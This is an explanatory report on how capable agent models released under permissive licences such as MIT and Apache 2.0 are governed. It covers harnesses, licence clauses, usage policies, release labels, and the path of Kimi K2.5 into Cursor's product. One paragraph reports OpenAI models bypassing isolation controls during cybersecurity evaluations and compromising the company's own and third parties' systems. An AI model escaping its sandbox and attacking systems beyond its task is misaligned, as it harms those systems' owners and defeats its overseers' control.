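# Governance of Capable Agent Models Released Openly Under Permissive Licences

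## What is published when an agent model is released openly

An agent model is an AI model trained to choose actions, such as clicks, commands and calls to other software, as well as write text. In an open release, the developer puts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, on a public website for anyone to download and run. The weights often come with a permissive licence, usually MIT or Apache 2.0. Both licences were written for ordinary software and let anyone use, change and resell the work on minimal conditions.

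Some very capable models now reach the public this way. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 under a lightly modified MIT licence. Its model card, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes it as an "agentic model". *AI Openness: 3 Years on From Llama 2* (2026), by the British open technology industry body OpenUK, lists the model's successor, K2.6, on similar terms, along with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. The Qwen family carries an Apache 2.0 licence and has more than 200,000 derivative versions on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) called the world's largest open-weights model. That month it ranked fourth for intelligence in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

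Some developers have become more restrictive. Alibaba made its Qwen 3.7 generation available only through its own cloud service. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026), which jointly investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, found that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### The agent loop

As Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, a language model on its own, which takes in text and returns text, is not an agent. It becomes one when the software around it, which engineers call the harness, supplies at least a memory, to carry information from one call to the next, and tools to act with. The core of the harness is a loop. The harness passes the model a task and an observation, such as a screenshot or the contents of a file. The model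 reasons about what to do and returns an action in a fixed format. The harness carries out the action and passes back the result as the next observation. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit.

Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, puts the loop in formal terms in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Write x for the task, aₙ for the action at step n and yₙ for the response that comes back. The model, π, gives a probability to each possible next action, and the harness carries out one drawn from

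π(aₙ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁).

An agent model chooses each action based on the history of the run, so a wrong action at step three becomes part of the input to every later step. An agent's actions also change its environment. Cursor defines the outcome of a run as the final state of the codebase the agent worked on, not its closing message. If a chatbot gets a file name wrong, a reader may catch the false sentence, but an agent that makes the same error while tidying a folder may delete the wrong file before anyone has read anything.

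In a serious case of this kind in July 2026, described by Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and systems belonging to third parties. OpenAI then built a test of how readily its models attack systems outside their task, and reported that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold under the harness and instructions of a finished product, compared with its research set-up. OpenAI produced this figure itself, from one evaluation. The models were not open-weight, but the result matters for open releases because a company that downloads weights gets no product harness unless it builds or finds one.

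The harness contains several distinct controls. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires a harness to have four elements: the loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters the model's input, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. Gertler and colleagues divide the same layer into eight parts. They separate the sandbox, which limits the files, networks and processes the agent can reach, from permissions, which determine which actions within those limits need a person's approval. An agent can wreck its own workspace inside a sound sandbox, and a cautious approval rule does not stop a process that has already escaped. A deployer told only that a product has a "security layer" therefore cannot tell which failure to worry about.

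Harnesses also change how capable a model appears. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Those scores represent about one task and six tasks solved, so the sixfold ratio deserves little weight. A comparison on 169 tasks from another programming benchmark provides stronger evidence. With the same model, a single package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

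### The pieces of a release

An open release of an agent model can include six things, though many releases lack at least one. They differ in kind, and much confusion comes from treating documents that only inform as binding.

| Piece | What it contains | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers | Software, in a loose sense: useless without programs to run them |
| Harness | The loop, tools, sandbox and permissions | Software, often separate from the weights |
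| Licence | Permission to use, change and pass on the work, with conditions | Legally binding |
| Acceptable use policy | Uses that the developer forbids or restricts | Binding only where a licence or service contract includes it |
| Model card | Intended uses, test results, limits and risks | Information |
| Release label | A word for maturity, such as "experimental" or "beta" | Information |

Of the items published with a model, the acceptable use policy varies most in legal force. Meta made its policy a condition of using Llama 2, its 2023 language model, by writing it into the licence. A developer who chooses plain MIT or Apache 2.0 can still use the model card to ask people to avoid certain uses, but the licence does not require them to comply.

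Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active at a time. Moonshot licenses both the weights and the accompanying code under the Modified MIT licence, according to its model card as reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI. In the card, Moonshot also says that the model works best with its own agent framework, Kimi Code CLI, which is a separate program and not part of the weights.

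The card's changelog entry for 29 January 2026, days after release, records two changes. Moonshot removed the default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's own, because it might cause "unexpected behaviours". It also corrected a wrong marker in the template that formats conversations. Neither change altered the weights. Anyone who had copied the files earlier in the week kept the old prompt and template until they fetched the new ones.

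### One model from upload to product

There are four roles between training and use. The developer trains and publishes the model, an adapter modifies it, a host serves it to others over a network, and a deployer uses it in a product or organisation. One company often fills several of these roles. Kimi K2.5's path into Cursor's product is unusually well documented, partly because it caused a small scandal.

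Moonshot, the developer, decided what went into the training, what the model card disclosed and which licence applied. It gave up most of its control when it uploaded the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general pattern in which the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the release, and the capacity for oversight moves to downstream companies. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open-weight models itself, so this account comes partly from within the industry.

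Several hosts then offered the model. NVIDIA (2026) serves Kimi K2.5 under its own trial terms and its own model licence, mentions the Modified MIT licence as additional information, and states that it neither owns nor developed the model. The same weights can therefore reach two customers under different contracts. Because a host runs the servers, it can log requests, filter them or close an account, powers that the developer has lost. Cursor's host was Fireworks AI. Moonshot described the arrangement as an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

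As adapter, Cursor changed the model substantially. It chose Kimi K2.5 after internal tests of coding knowledge and running speed, then continued the training on a large body of mostly code. Next it applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. This last stage ran in the same harness that Cursor's customers use, and it shaped the model's conduct as well as its skill. Cursor penalised the model for opening to-do items and abandoning them, and watched for odd habits, such as a drift towards using the terminal for everything. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, a Cursor executive said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total computing effort. Moonshot's published test results no longer describe the resulting model, Composer 2, because it scores differently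 from Kimi K2.5 on benchmarks.

Cursor was also a deployer, because it put Composer 2 into its own product and built the controls around it. Its customers are deployers too, because they decide which code the agent may touch and who reviews the changes. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, members of Congress said Cursor had more than 50,000 business customers and over a million daily users.

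Those customers did not at first know whose model they were running, because Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming Kimi. The House committees credit an independent developer with discovering the connection, while The Decoder, in *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), credits Moonshot's own staff. Moonshot's weights had reached customers in heavily altered form, with permission to use them passed on through Fireworks, but without Moonshot's model card. By November Cursor's parent company had told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models, though Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, notes that it has made no decision and set no timetable.

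Cursor had a commercial agreement in the chain, but neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept an agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Permissive licences allow this, but they leave the developer with no list of customers to warn when something goes wrong. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers, and one of them handles about 80,000 guest and host conversations a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had put 25 Chinese model families to real use, spending at least $5,000 on each, and that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months. The committees' chairmen were arguing against Chinese models, but these figures come from the companies, which had little reason to exaggerate them.

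### Open weights, open source and finished products

Moonshot calls Kimi K2.5 "open-source" in its model card, and many developers use the same term for similar models. Tse and colleagues prefer "open-weight" for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because most such releases leave out the training data and the process that produced the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for AI in October 2024. Foster (2025) explains in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* that this definition requires the freedom to use a system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. A developer must also release the training code and enough information about the data for others to recreate it. OpenUK counts only five models that have passed the Initiative's validation.

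Kimi K2.5 would fall short of this definition. Its entry in the European Open Source AI Index, which grades each component separately, records public weights and no training code. A rival definition from the Open Weights Alliance requires only the freedoms to use and share. In 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries acknowledged that the meaning of both terms "remains disputed". With the weights alone, a company can run, test and retrain the model, but if the tests reveal strange behaviour, it cannot go back to the training data to find the source.

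Neither term indicates whether a model is finished. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, that "open" describes a system's licence and does not establish whom the system benefits. It does not establish the system's maturity either, because a developer can attach the same MIT licence to a polished model or to an early experiment. To call a model production-ready, someone must have shown that it meets stated limits on failure, security and support in a particular use.

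Openness and maturity are therefore separate scales. Composer 2 is proprietary and in daily commercial use. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was also closed, but it was a preview, which the company offered to a selected group from April 2026. Microsoft's Fara models, which operate a web browser, have an MIT licence and are labelled "experimental". Qwen is open and in heavy production use at Airbnb, but the maturity is in the system that Airbnb built, not in the files that Alibaba uploaded. Another company could download the same files and have nothing fit for customers. In practice the scales may well correlate, since a vendor that charges for a hosted model has more reason to offer support with it. But nothing in a licence guarantees the link, and OpenUK judges that production readiness and outside circumstances now delay the adoption of models more than lack of capability does.

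A company that downloads an experimental agent under a permissive licence therefore has broad permission to use it but little assurance from the developer. It needs to know what the licence allows and what, if anything, the developer has promised by calling the agent experimental. If the licence allows uses that the developer's promises don't cover, someone has to provide the missing testing, controls and support. It matters a good deal whether that is the developer, the adapter, the host or the company itself.

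## What a permissive licence allows and what it cannot forbid

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let users do things the owner could otherwise sue over, and they free the owner from most responsibility for the results. Both are much older than open-weight models. The MIT licence descends from forms that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used to release its own code, and Apache 2.0 dates from January 2004. Most of their clauses work tolerably well for weights, but a few fit badly, and neither licence lets the developer prohibit particular uses.

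### The MIT licence

The standard text, reproduced in Choose License's *MIT License*, allows anyone who obtains a copy to "deal in the Software without restriction", which includes using, copying, modifying, sublicensing and selling it. *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), a lawyer's commentary, describes the licence as a promise not to sue. "Deal in" has no fixed meaning in copyright or patent law, so a court would ask what the two sides understood by it, and would find the wording deliberately open-ended. That gives a user a strong defence even for a use that nobody had in mind. If a developer publishes a browsing agent under MIT for research and later discovers that a brokerage is using it to place trades for clients, the developer has already given permission for that use.

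The MIT licence grants rights to "this software and associated documentation files". It is debatable whether model weights count as software, but a developer who puts the MIT text in a repository full of weights presumably means to include them. Some developers have rewritten the definition to settle the question. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which applies to its coding agent model Devstral 2, covers "the weights of this model". The licence file in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository lists weights, parameters, configuration files, and the code for running and training the model.

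The MIT licence grants permission to "use" the software, a verb that also appears in the American patent statute, which suggests that the owner is licensing patents as well as copyright. But the permission comes from the copyright holder, who may not own the relevant patents, and the rest of the wording mostly concerns copyright. *The MIT License, Line by Line* concludes that any patent licence in the text is very unclear. A company that builds on an MIT-licensed model therefore cannot be certain that the developer has promised not to enforce a patent on, say, the model's architecture.

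The licence grants permission on the condition that anyone who passes on a copy, or a "substantial portion" of one, includes the copyright notice and the licence text. Someone who leaves them out loses the permission, at least in theory, and risks a copyright suit. With ordinary software, the condition means that each new recipient learns who wrote the code and what they may do with it. It achieves less for weights. A host that serves a model over a network sends its customers answers, not copies, so it need not send them the notice. Under the plain MIT text, Cursor could have sold Composer 2 as an online service without telling any customer about Kimi. The condition is also hard to apply when someone merges two models by averaging their weights, because the result may keep no number from either intact, and the licence offers no way to tell whether it contains a substantial portion of each.

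Under the MIT licence, the developer provides the software "as is" and excludes the promises that American sales law reads into a sale unless the parties opt out. One is merchantability, which means that the goods are of at least average quality and fit for their ordinary purpose. Another is fitness for a particular purpose, which arises when the seller knows that the buyer is relying on the seller to supply something for that purpose. A third is that the goods do not infringe anyone else's rights. So the developer of an agent model does not promise that the model performs about as well as comparable agents, that it can process invoices, or that nobody with rights in the training data will bring a claim.

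The last sentence disclaims liability for any claim, whether in contract, in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) or on another basis. If an agent deletes a company's customer records, the licence leaves the loss with the company. Statutes and courts may not always uphold this disclaimer, but it makes the developer's intent clear to a deployer.

### Apache 2.0

Apache 2.0, whose full text appears in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, settles several things that MIT leaves open. Section 2 grants a copyright licence that is perpetual, worldwide and irrevocable, so long as the user follows the terms. The MIT text contains none of those three words. A developer that regrets publishing an agent under Apache 2.0 can stop offering the files, but it cannot withdraw the permission from people who already have them.

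Under Section 3, each contributor licenses the patent claims that its contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the work it was added to. This would probably cover a patent on the model's architecture but not one on a harness that someone later builds around the model. The section also discourages patent litigation. If a company runs a service on an Apache-licensed model and sues a competitor, alleging that the model infringes one of its own patents, the company loses all the patent licences it received for the model on the day it files the suit. It keeps the copyright licence.

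Section 4 of the Apache 2.0 licence sets the terms for redistribution. A redistributor must include the licence, put a prominent notice on any files it has changed, keep the existing notices and, if the original came with a file called NOTICE, carry over the attributions in it. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, changes the weight files, so a developer who redistributes a fine-tuned model must state that it changed them. The developer need not describe the change or test the model again. It could train away a model's refusals and meet the requirement with a line that read "weights modified". It may also put its own terms on the modified version, so openly licensed weights can end up in a closed product. As with MIT, a company that runs the model in-house or serves it over a network does not distribute copies, so it does not have to provide these notices.

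Apache's definition of the "Source" form also fits models awkwardly. The duty to keep notices applies to this form, which the licence defines as the preferred form for making modifications. For a program, that is the code a person writes, but for a model it could be the weights, since people who adapt a model usually start from them, or the training data and code, which most developers do not release.

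Sections 7 and 8 of the Apache License 2.0 disclaim warranties and liability, much as the end of the MIT licence does, but more bluntly. Users are "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using" the work, and they assume the risks. The excluded losses include work stoppage and "computer failure or malfunction", which a faulty agent could plausibly cause. The exclusion does not apply where the law imposes liability regardless, and the licence gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples.

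Section 9 allows a redistributor to sell support, a warranty or protection against legal claims, provided that it does so in its own name and shields the other contributors from any resulting liability. A deployer that wants some of the missing assurance can therefore try to buy it from a company that hosts or adapts the model, but is less likely to get it from the developer. OpenAI, for example, offers no debugging or implementation help to anyone who runs its open-weight models on their own machines.

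### Whether copyright protects weights

Both licences assume that the developer owns something it can license. Copyright protects works with human authors, but an automated training process produces the weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, find no settled precedent on whether copyright protects weights and, citing the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley, think it unlikely. Apache 2.0 defines the licensed "Work" as a "work of authorship" and requires a derivative to be an original work of authorship too. If a court decided that nobody had authored a set of weights, neither the model nor its fine-tuned versions would fit those definitions.

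A ruling that copyright does not protect model weights would do most deployers little harm, because they would not need permission to copy the weights. The developer would lose more, because a user who stripped out the notices would not infringe copyright. The doubt concerns only the weights. American courts have long treated source code as copyrightable, so the harness and scripts in the same repository would stay protected, and anyone who copied those would still have to follow the licence.

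The same uncertainty is a much bigger problem for licences that restrict use. A developer who writes "no military use" into a copyright licence relies on the threat of a copyright suit. Without copyright, the developer would need a contract, which the other party must agree to. Chae and colleagues therefore propose a rewritten Apache licence that covers "intellectual property or other rights" instead of copyright alone. That wording covers more than copyright, but it cannot create a right that the law does not recognise.

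However freely a developer licenses its weights, a newspaper or an artist may still have a claim over the data used to train them. Under MIT and Apache 2.0, the deployer bears that risk without help from the developer.

### Why open-source licences do not limit uses

The gap in both licences is deliberate. Criterion 6 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids an open-source licence from restricting the use of a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. According to the annotation, the main aim was to prevent licences that shut out commercial users. Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group. The Initiative applies this even to export controls, which a licence may warn users about but may not include among its own terms.

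Earlier licences give some support to this strictness. The University of California, Berkeley once released an electronic design program on terms that barred the South African police from using it. After apartheid ended, every derived version still had to carry the ban. The JSON licence shows a different problem, that of a vague restriction. It adds the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil" to the MIT text. *The MIT License, Line by Line* treats it as a cautionary example that has mainly made work for lawyers. A compliance officer could probably do little with the clause, and it seems unlikely to deter anyone with bad intentions.

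An AI developer's list of forbidden uses is usually more precise, but the same rule against limiting fields of use applies. Even a sensible ban, such as one on medical diagnosis, would break that rule. A developer who wants both an accepted open-source licence and a ban must put the ban elsewhere, usually in a separate policy.

Criterion 10 makes the separate policy harder to enforce. It rules out licences that require users to click "I agree", because people often get copies from places that have no such button. A developer can still put a button on its own download page, but a permissive licence lets anyone who clicks it upload the files elsewhere. People who download those copies get the same rights without agreeing to anything beyond the licence.

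### A usage policy beside the licence

A usage policy published alongside a permissive licence may add little. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under Apache 2.0. The *gpt-oss-20b* repository contains the licence and, in a separate file, a two-sentence usage policy. One sentence expresses the hope that people will use the company's tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically". The other states that by using the model "you agree to comply with all applicable law". Hugging Face called this a "minimal usage policy" when it announced the models, which seems fair because users already had to obey the law.

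OpenAI tells users that the Apache permission is "subject to our gpt-oss usage policy". The Apache text does not support this well, because it makes the grant subject to the terms of "this License", which it defines as sections 1 to 9. The USAGE_POLICY file is not part of those sections. Moving the policy's text into the NOTICE file would not help, because section 4 makes that file's contents purely informational.

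The policy is also easy to lose. The file in the smaller model's repository originally named the larger model, which dkundel-openai and Enes corrected in *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*. Another Hugging Face user, Kenan023214, removed the file from a different repository in *Delete USAGE_POLICY*. The redistribution terms do not appear to forbid this, because they require people to pass on the licence and its notices but do not mention a policy.

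The conflict is sharper with Alibaba's Qwen, because the company's rules are more substantial. Alibaba's *Model Governance* prohibits fraud and unauthorised surveillance, among much else, and requires a qualified professional to review the model's output before it informs high-risk decisions in healthcare, law or finance. If a lender downloaded a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 and built an agent that rejected loan applications with no human review, it would break Alibaba's rule but not the licence.

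Alibaba would struggle to enforce the rule against the lender. It would first have to show that the lender had agreed to it. Chae and colleagues explain that a public licence like Apache 2.0 doesn't need agreement because it only grants permission, whereas a list of prohibitions generally does. American courts have been sceptical of terms placed behind a web link when users had no real notice of them. Qwen's model cards and licences do not mention its usage policy, so notice would be a problem here too. The lender could also point out that the licence expressly allows what it did. Alibaba would probably never hear of the case anyway. Its listed penalties include removing content, limiting accounts and cutting off access, which work when Alibaba hosts the model but not when the lender does.

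Chae and colleagues go further and argue that Apache 2.0 leaves "no doctrinal room" for limits on use. They rest this partly on section 9, which they read as removing the need for acceptance, but that section is about warranties. Their case is sound enough without it, given the breadth of section 2, but may be too strong as a general rule. If a user signed a separate contract, a court could hold that user to it even though the public licence was wider. The developer would still have no claim against anyone who got the files from somebody else.

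### How common permissive licences and policies are

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 307 (61.4%) had permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. For 89 of those, the developer had built the policy into a custom licence, as Meta does with Llama. The other 17 were versions of Google's Gemma, which has a separate policy.

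The second figure depends heavily on whether Qwen's usage policy is counted. The researchers left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and including them would raise the share with some kind of policy to about 40%. The lower figure is more informative for a deployer, since few people will read a policy that the download page does not mention.

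Another 75 models, or 15%, had no explicit licence. Under copyright law, no licence means no permission, though people sometimes assume otherwise, and a company that uses such a model has less protection than it would under a restrictive licence. An MIT label can also leave out terms that apply. DeepSeek put an MIT licence on the smaller models it trained to imitate its large one, but these are also subject to the terms of the base models it built them on.

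The sample covers popular models of all kinds, not just agents, and downloads only roughly indicate which models companies use in products. The sample also predates several of the strictest licences for large agent models, which came out later in 2026.

### Licences that add restrictions

Most developers who want more control than MIT or Apache 2.0 allows have kept the MIT wording and added a clause or two.

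| Licence | Who or what faces a restriction | What the licence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible-AI licences | Listed uses, such as deception, exploitation and some medical or legal uses | Avoid those uses |
| OpenMDW | No use and no group of users | Keep the licence and notices |
| Devstral 2 | Companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue | Obtain a commercial licence |
| Kimi K2 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display "Kimi K2" prominently |
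| Kimi K3 | Hosts with more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months | Pass a security review by Z.AI |

If a clause allows a small company to do something but forbids a large company from doing the same thing, the purpose of the clause is probably financial.

Responsible-AI licences pass this test as safety measures because they put the list of forbidden uses inside the licence, so a small company and a large one face the same limits. The version that accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion restricts discriminatory and exploitative uses, among others. This approach also removes the conflict with the permissions the licence grants and gives users better notice. It does not help the developer detect a breach, and the licence still depends on rights in the weights that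 may not exist.

Devstral 2 fails the test. A company above the revenue limit has no rights under the licence, which VentureBeat points out rules out even internal use. Mistral refers such companies to its sales team or its own hosted service. The limit applies regardless of what the model is used for, so a hospital group with large revenues could not use it to tidy its own code, though a small firm could use it to write spam. The limit is based on the previous month's revenue, so a growing company can lose its permission from one month to the next. It also includes the revenue of a user's employer, which seems to cover an employee of a large company who experiments at home. The clause refers to itself as the restriction "in (b)", although the licence has no paragraph (b). Mistral released the smaller Devstral Small 2 under plain Apache 2.0.

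Kimi K2's added clause, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* records in full, requires only credit. Kimi K2.5 has the same clause with its own name substituted. The requirement is closer to advertising than to safety, though it would let users of the largest products know whose model they were using. Cursor's silence about Kimi was not necessarily a breach, because its commercial arrangement with Fireworks could have replaced the public terms. Specialists disagree on how to classify the licence. ScanCode lists it as permissive, Chae and colleagues leave it out of their permissive count, and Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*, regards it as incompatible with the Open Source Definition.

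Moonshot dropped the MIT name from its licence for Kimi K3 and added more conditions. A company that sells access to language models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million a year, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. The blog Interconnected called this threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Internal use and access through partners certified by Moonshot are exempt. Ordinary products with the model built into particular features do not count as hosting, though the largest must display the name "Kimi K3". In principle, Moonshot could use its agreements to require hosts to monitor use or add safety filters, but the licence does not oblige it to, so the clause looks like a way to share in the hosts' income. The licence also requires users to comply with the law, much as OpenAI's policy does,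 but it makes this a condition of the permission itself, so Moonshot would have a stronger argument if someone broke the requirement.

Alibaba now divides its range in a similar way. As eWeek reported in August 2026, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 is available under Apache 2.0. Certain businesses with more than $50 million in annual revenue, including those that offer an "AI work assistant", need a separate licence for the much larger Max version. That phrase could cover companies that deploy agents as well as those that host models. eWeek sees the free model as a way to attract customers who will later pay for the bigger one.

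GLM-5.3 is the hardest to classify, because its condition is explicitly about security. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence follows MIT almost word for word, but requires the largest hosts to pass a review before any commercial use. Z.AI alone decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, the model solved 105 of 869 tasks within a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for its predecessor. Z.AI also delayed releasing the weights because of this risk.

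The licence's security review applies only to companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, which are the hosts most likely to have strong security already. Small hosts with no controls and individuals who download the weights need no review. Z.AI also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under plain MIT, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, against 94,403 for the main model. A handful of giant cloud companies may serve a large share of users, so a few reviews could cover a lot of use. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether Z.AI is using the review to check security or to bargain. The clause probably improves safety a little, and it certainly gives Z.AI leverage over the biggest cloud companies.

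OpenMDW instead tries to fit permissive terms to models. According to PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*, a post promoting the licence, it covers weights, code, data and documentation together. It grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law, so a user need not know which of them protects weights. It places no restrictions on a model's output, and a user who starts a patent suit over the materials loses the licence. This removes much of the legal doubt about weights, but gives a developer no more control over how a model is used than MIT does.

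### The case for permissive terms and the case against

Legal certainty is the most practical argument for permissive terms. Lawyers know MIT and Apache 2.0 well, and a company can approve them once and reuse the decision for hundreds of models. Each custom licence needs its own review, which can turn up problems like Devstral's stray "(b)". Restrictions can also drive users away. Willison argued in April 2025 that Llama's licence had become a liability because companies could choose other good models with fewer conditions.

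Permissive terms also make it easy to build on a model. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, although the models' quality and range of sizes must be part of the reason. Researchers can modify a model and publish the result for others to check, which is the Open Source Initiative's reason for protecting derived works. A hospital or a bank can adapt a model on its own machines without sending sensitive records to an outside company, as Alibaba's *Why Open Weight?* stresses. Permissive terms also limit a developer's power over its rivals. A developer that has chosen MIT cannot pick who may compete with it, whereas Mistral may refuse a commercial licence for Devstral 2 "at its sole discretion" and Moonshot can decline to deal with a rival host.

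A permissive licence gives up the developer's main legal means of objecting to a harmful use. This matters less for fraud or hacking, because criminals ignore licences, than for companies that are careless but law-abiding. A lender's lawyers will read a model's licence before the company builds on it, and a clause requiring human review of loan decisions might well change the design. They are much less likely to come across a policy on another website. If restrictions on use have a benefit, it is probably that they reach companies that would follow a rule if it appeared in a document they had to read.

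Nobody has shown how large that benefit is. Chae and colleagues, who favour adding a use policy to the licence, list measuring its effect on misuse among their open questions. They also accept that lawsuits across many countries would be slow and that breaches are hard to detect. Some of their other proposals would not need a new licence. Even for models under the MIT licence, a site such as Hugging Face could show the safety information before a download begins, take reports of misuse, and remove models that people repeatedly abuse.

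## What labels and model cards tell a deployer

MIT and Apache licences make no promises to a deployer, who can instead look for information about a model in its release label and model card. Neither is binding, but together they contain most of what a developer tells the public about how its model behaves.

### Release labels and their usual meanings

Software companies used words like "beta" long before AI developers borrowed them. The table gives their rough meanings. Microsoft and Google both define "preview" and their own terms for finished models, and Google also defines "experimental". Neither company's list includes "research preview" or "beta", so the entries for those reflect ordinary usage.

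| Label | Testing | Support | Stability | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Early and incomplete | Little or none | May change or disappear at short notice | Developers willing to send feedback |
| Research preview | Enough to show that an idea works | Little or none | No commitment | Researchers and curious developers |
| Beta or preview | Wider, with known gaps | Some, with short notice of changes | May still change | Early customers |
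| Generally available or stable | The vendor considers the model ready for production | Full, until a retirement date | Mostly fixed | All customers |

No shared standard defines labels such as "preview" and "experimental" for AI models, and large vendors give conflicting advice. Microsoft, whose Foundry service hosts models from many developers, describes previews as experimental and does not recommend them for production. Google says a preview "may be used for production" and promises at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing one. A company that bans previews from its products would exclude some models that Google allows in production. Google's terms have also changed. Its earlier guide, *Experimental models*, classified experimental models as a type of preview and ruled out production use.

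A word can even have two meanings within one service. In Microsoft's documentation, a "deprecated" model still works for existing customers, but in the same service's API, "Deprecated" means the model is gone and requests to it will fail.

The label also depends on who hosts the model. In a 2026 retirement schedule, Microsoft listed OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as generally available when Microsoft sold it directly, but as a preview when Fireworks AI supplied it through the same catalogue. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the same two labels. Microsoft also listed every Claude model as a preview, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the restricted Mythos Preview, so the label did not show whether a developer was holding a model back or the model just had a newer hosting arrangement. One customer, Raisbeck (2025), asked in *Is the DeepSeek-R1 model still in preview?* why the catalogue still labelled the model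 a preview when Microsoft had announced it as generally available, and a Microsoft moderator replied that it was a preview.

For hosted models, a label has practical consequences. Microsoft closes a generally available model to new customers 12 months after launch and retires it after 18, with at least 60 days' notice. It may retire a preview after about 90 days, with 30 days' notice, and either moves customers to a replacement or ends their access. The label also affects where a model is available, because Microsoft does not offer previews in its US government cloud.

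Most of what a release label covers is irrelevant once a company has downloaded the weights. The files stay the same unless the company changes them, and no vendor can force an upgrade or switch the model off, so in this respect an experimental model is as stable as a finished one. The label then reflects only the developer's opinion of the model's quality and safety, and neither Microsoft nor Google sets a test for these. Microsoft calls generally available models "production-ready", but its definition covers fixed weights and interfaces and sets no limit on how often a model may fail.

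### The Fara-7B release

Microsoft Research released Fara-7B on 24 November 2025. The model operates a web browser by viewing screenshots and choosing clicks and keystrokes. With seven billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a personal computer. Microsoft trained it from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL and published the result under the MIT licence.

In its launch post for Fara-7B, Microsoft Research called the model an "experimental release" and a "research preview", but also encouraged people to build things "beyond pure research", such as agents that book travel or manage accounts. A reader could take these labels as a warning against relying on the model or as an invitation to start building.

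Microsoft Research's model card, *Fara-7B* (2025), contains neither phrase. Someone who finds the model on Hugging Face, where it had 81,458 downloads in one month, would have to work out that it is experimental from cautions near the end of the card. The table sorts the card's main statements by kind and applies them to a company that wants to sell a travel-booking service.

| Statement in the card | Kind | Consequence for the company |
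|---|---|---|
| MIT licence | Permission | It may build and sell the service |
| Acceptable use policy: "N/A" | Permission | No separate policy narrows the licence |
| Primary uses include shopping, travel booking and account workflows | Advice | Microsoft had such tasks in mind |
| Avoid commercial, high-stakes or regulated domains | Advice | Microsoft discourages the service, but launching it breaches no term |
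| Use a sandbox and human monitoring | Advice | The company must set up both |
| Do not share sensitive data | Advice | Bookings usually need names and payment details |
| The model refuses tasks that violate "usage policy" | Trained behaviour | Some customers' requests may fail |
| The model stops before purchases, emails and sign-ins | Trained behaviour | A person has to finish each booking |

The list of primary uses is hard to reconcile with the advice against commercial use. "Commercial domains" could mean business use or commercial websites, and an agent that shops can hardly avoid commercial websites. Microsoft probably meant that individuals could try these tasks on their own machines while companies should hold off selling the results. That would be sensible, but the card does not include it. Its section on out-of-scope uses covers languages other than English and compliance with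 the law, but not commerce. The advice against commercial use appears much later, after the benchmark results.

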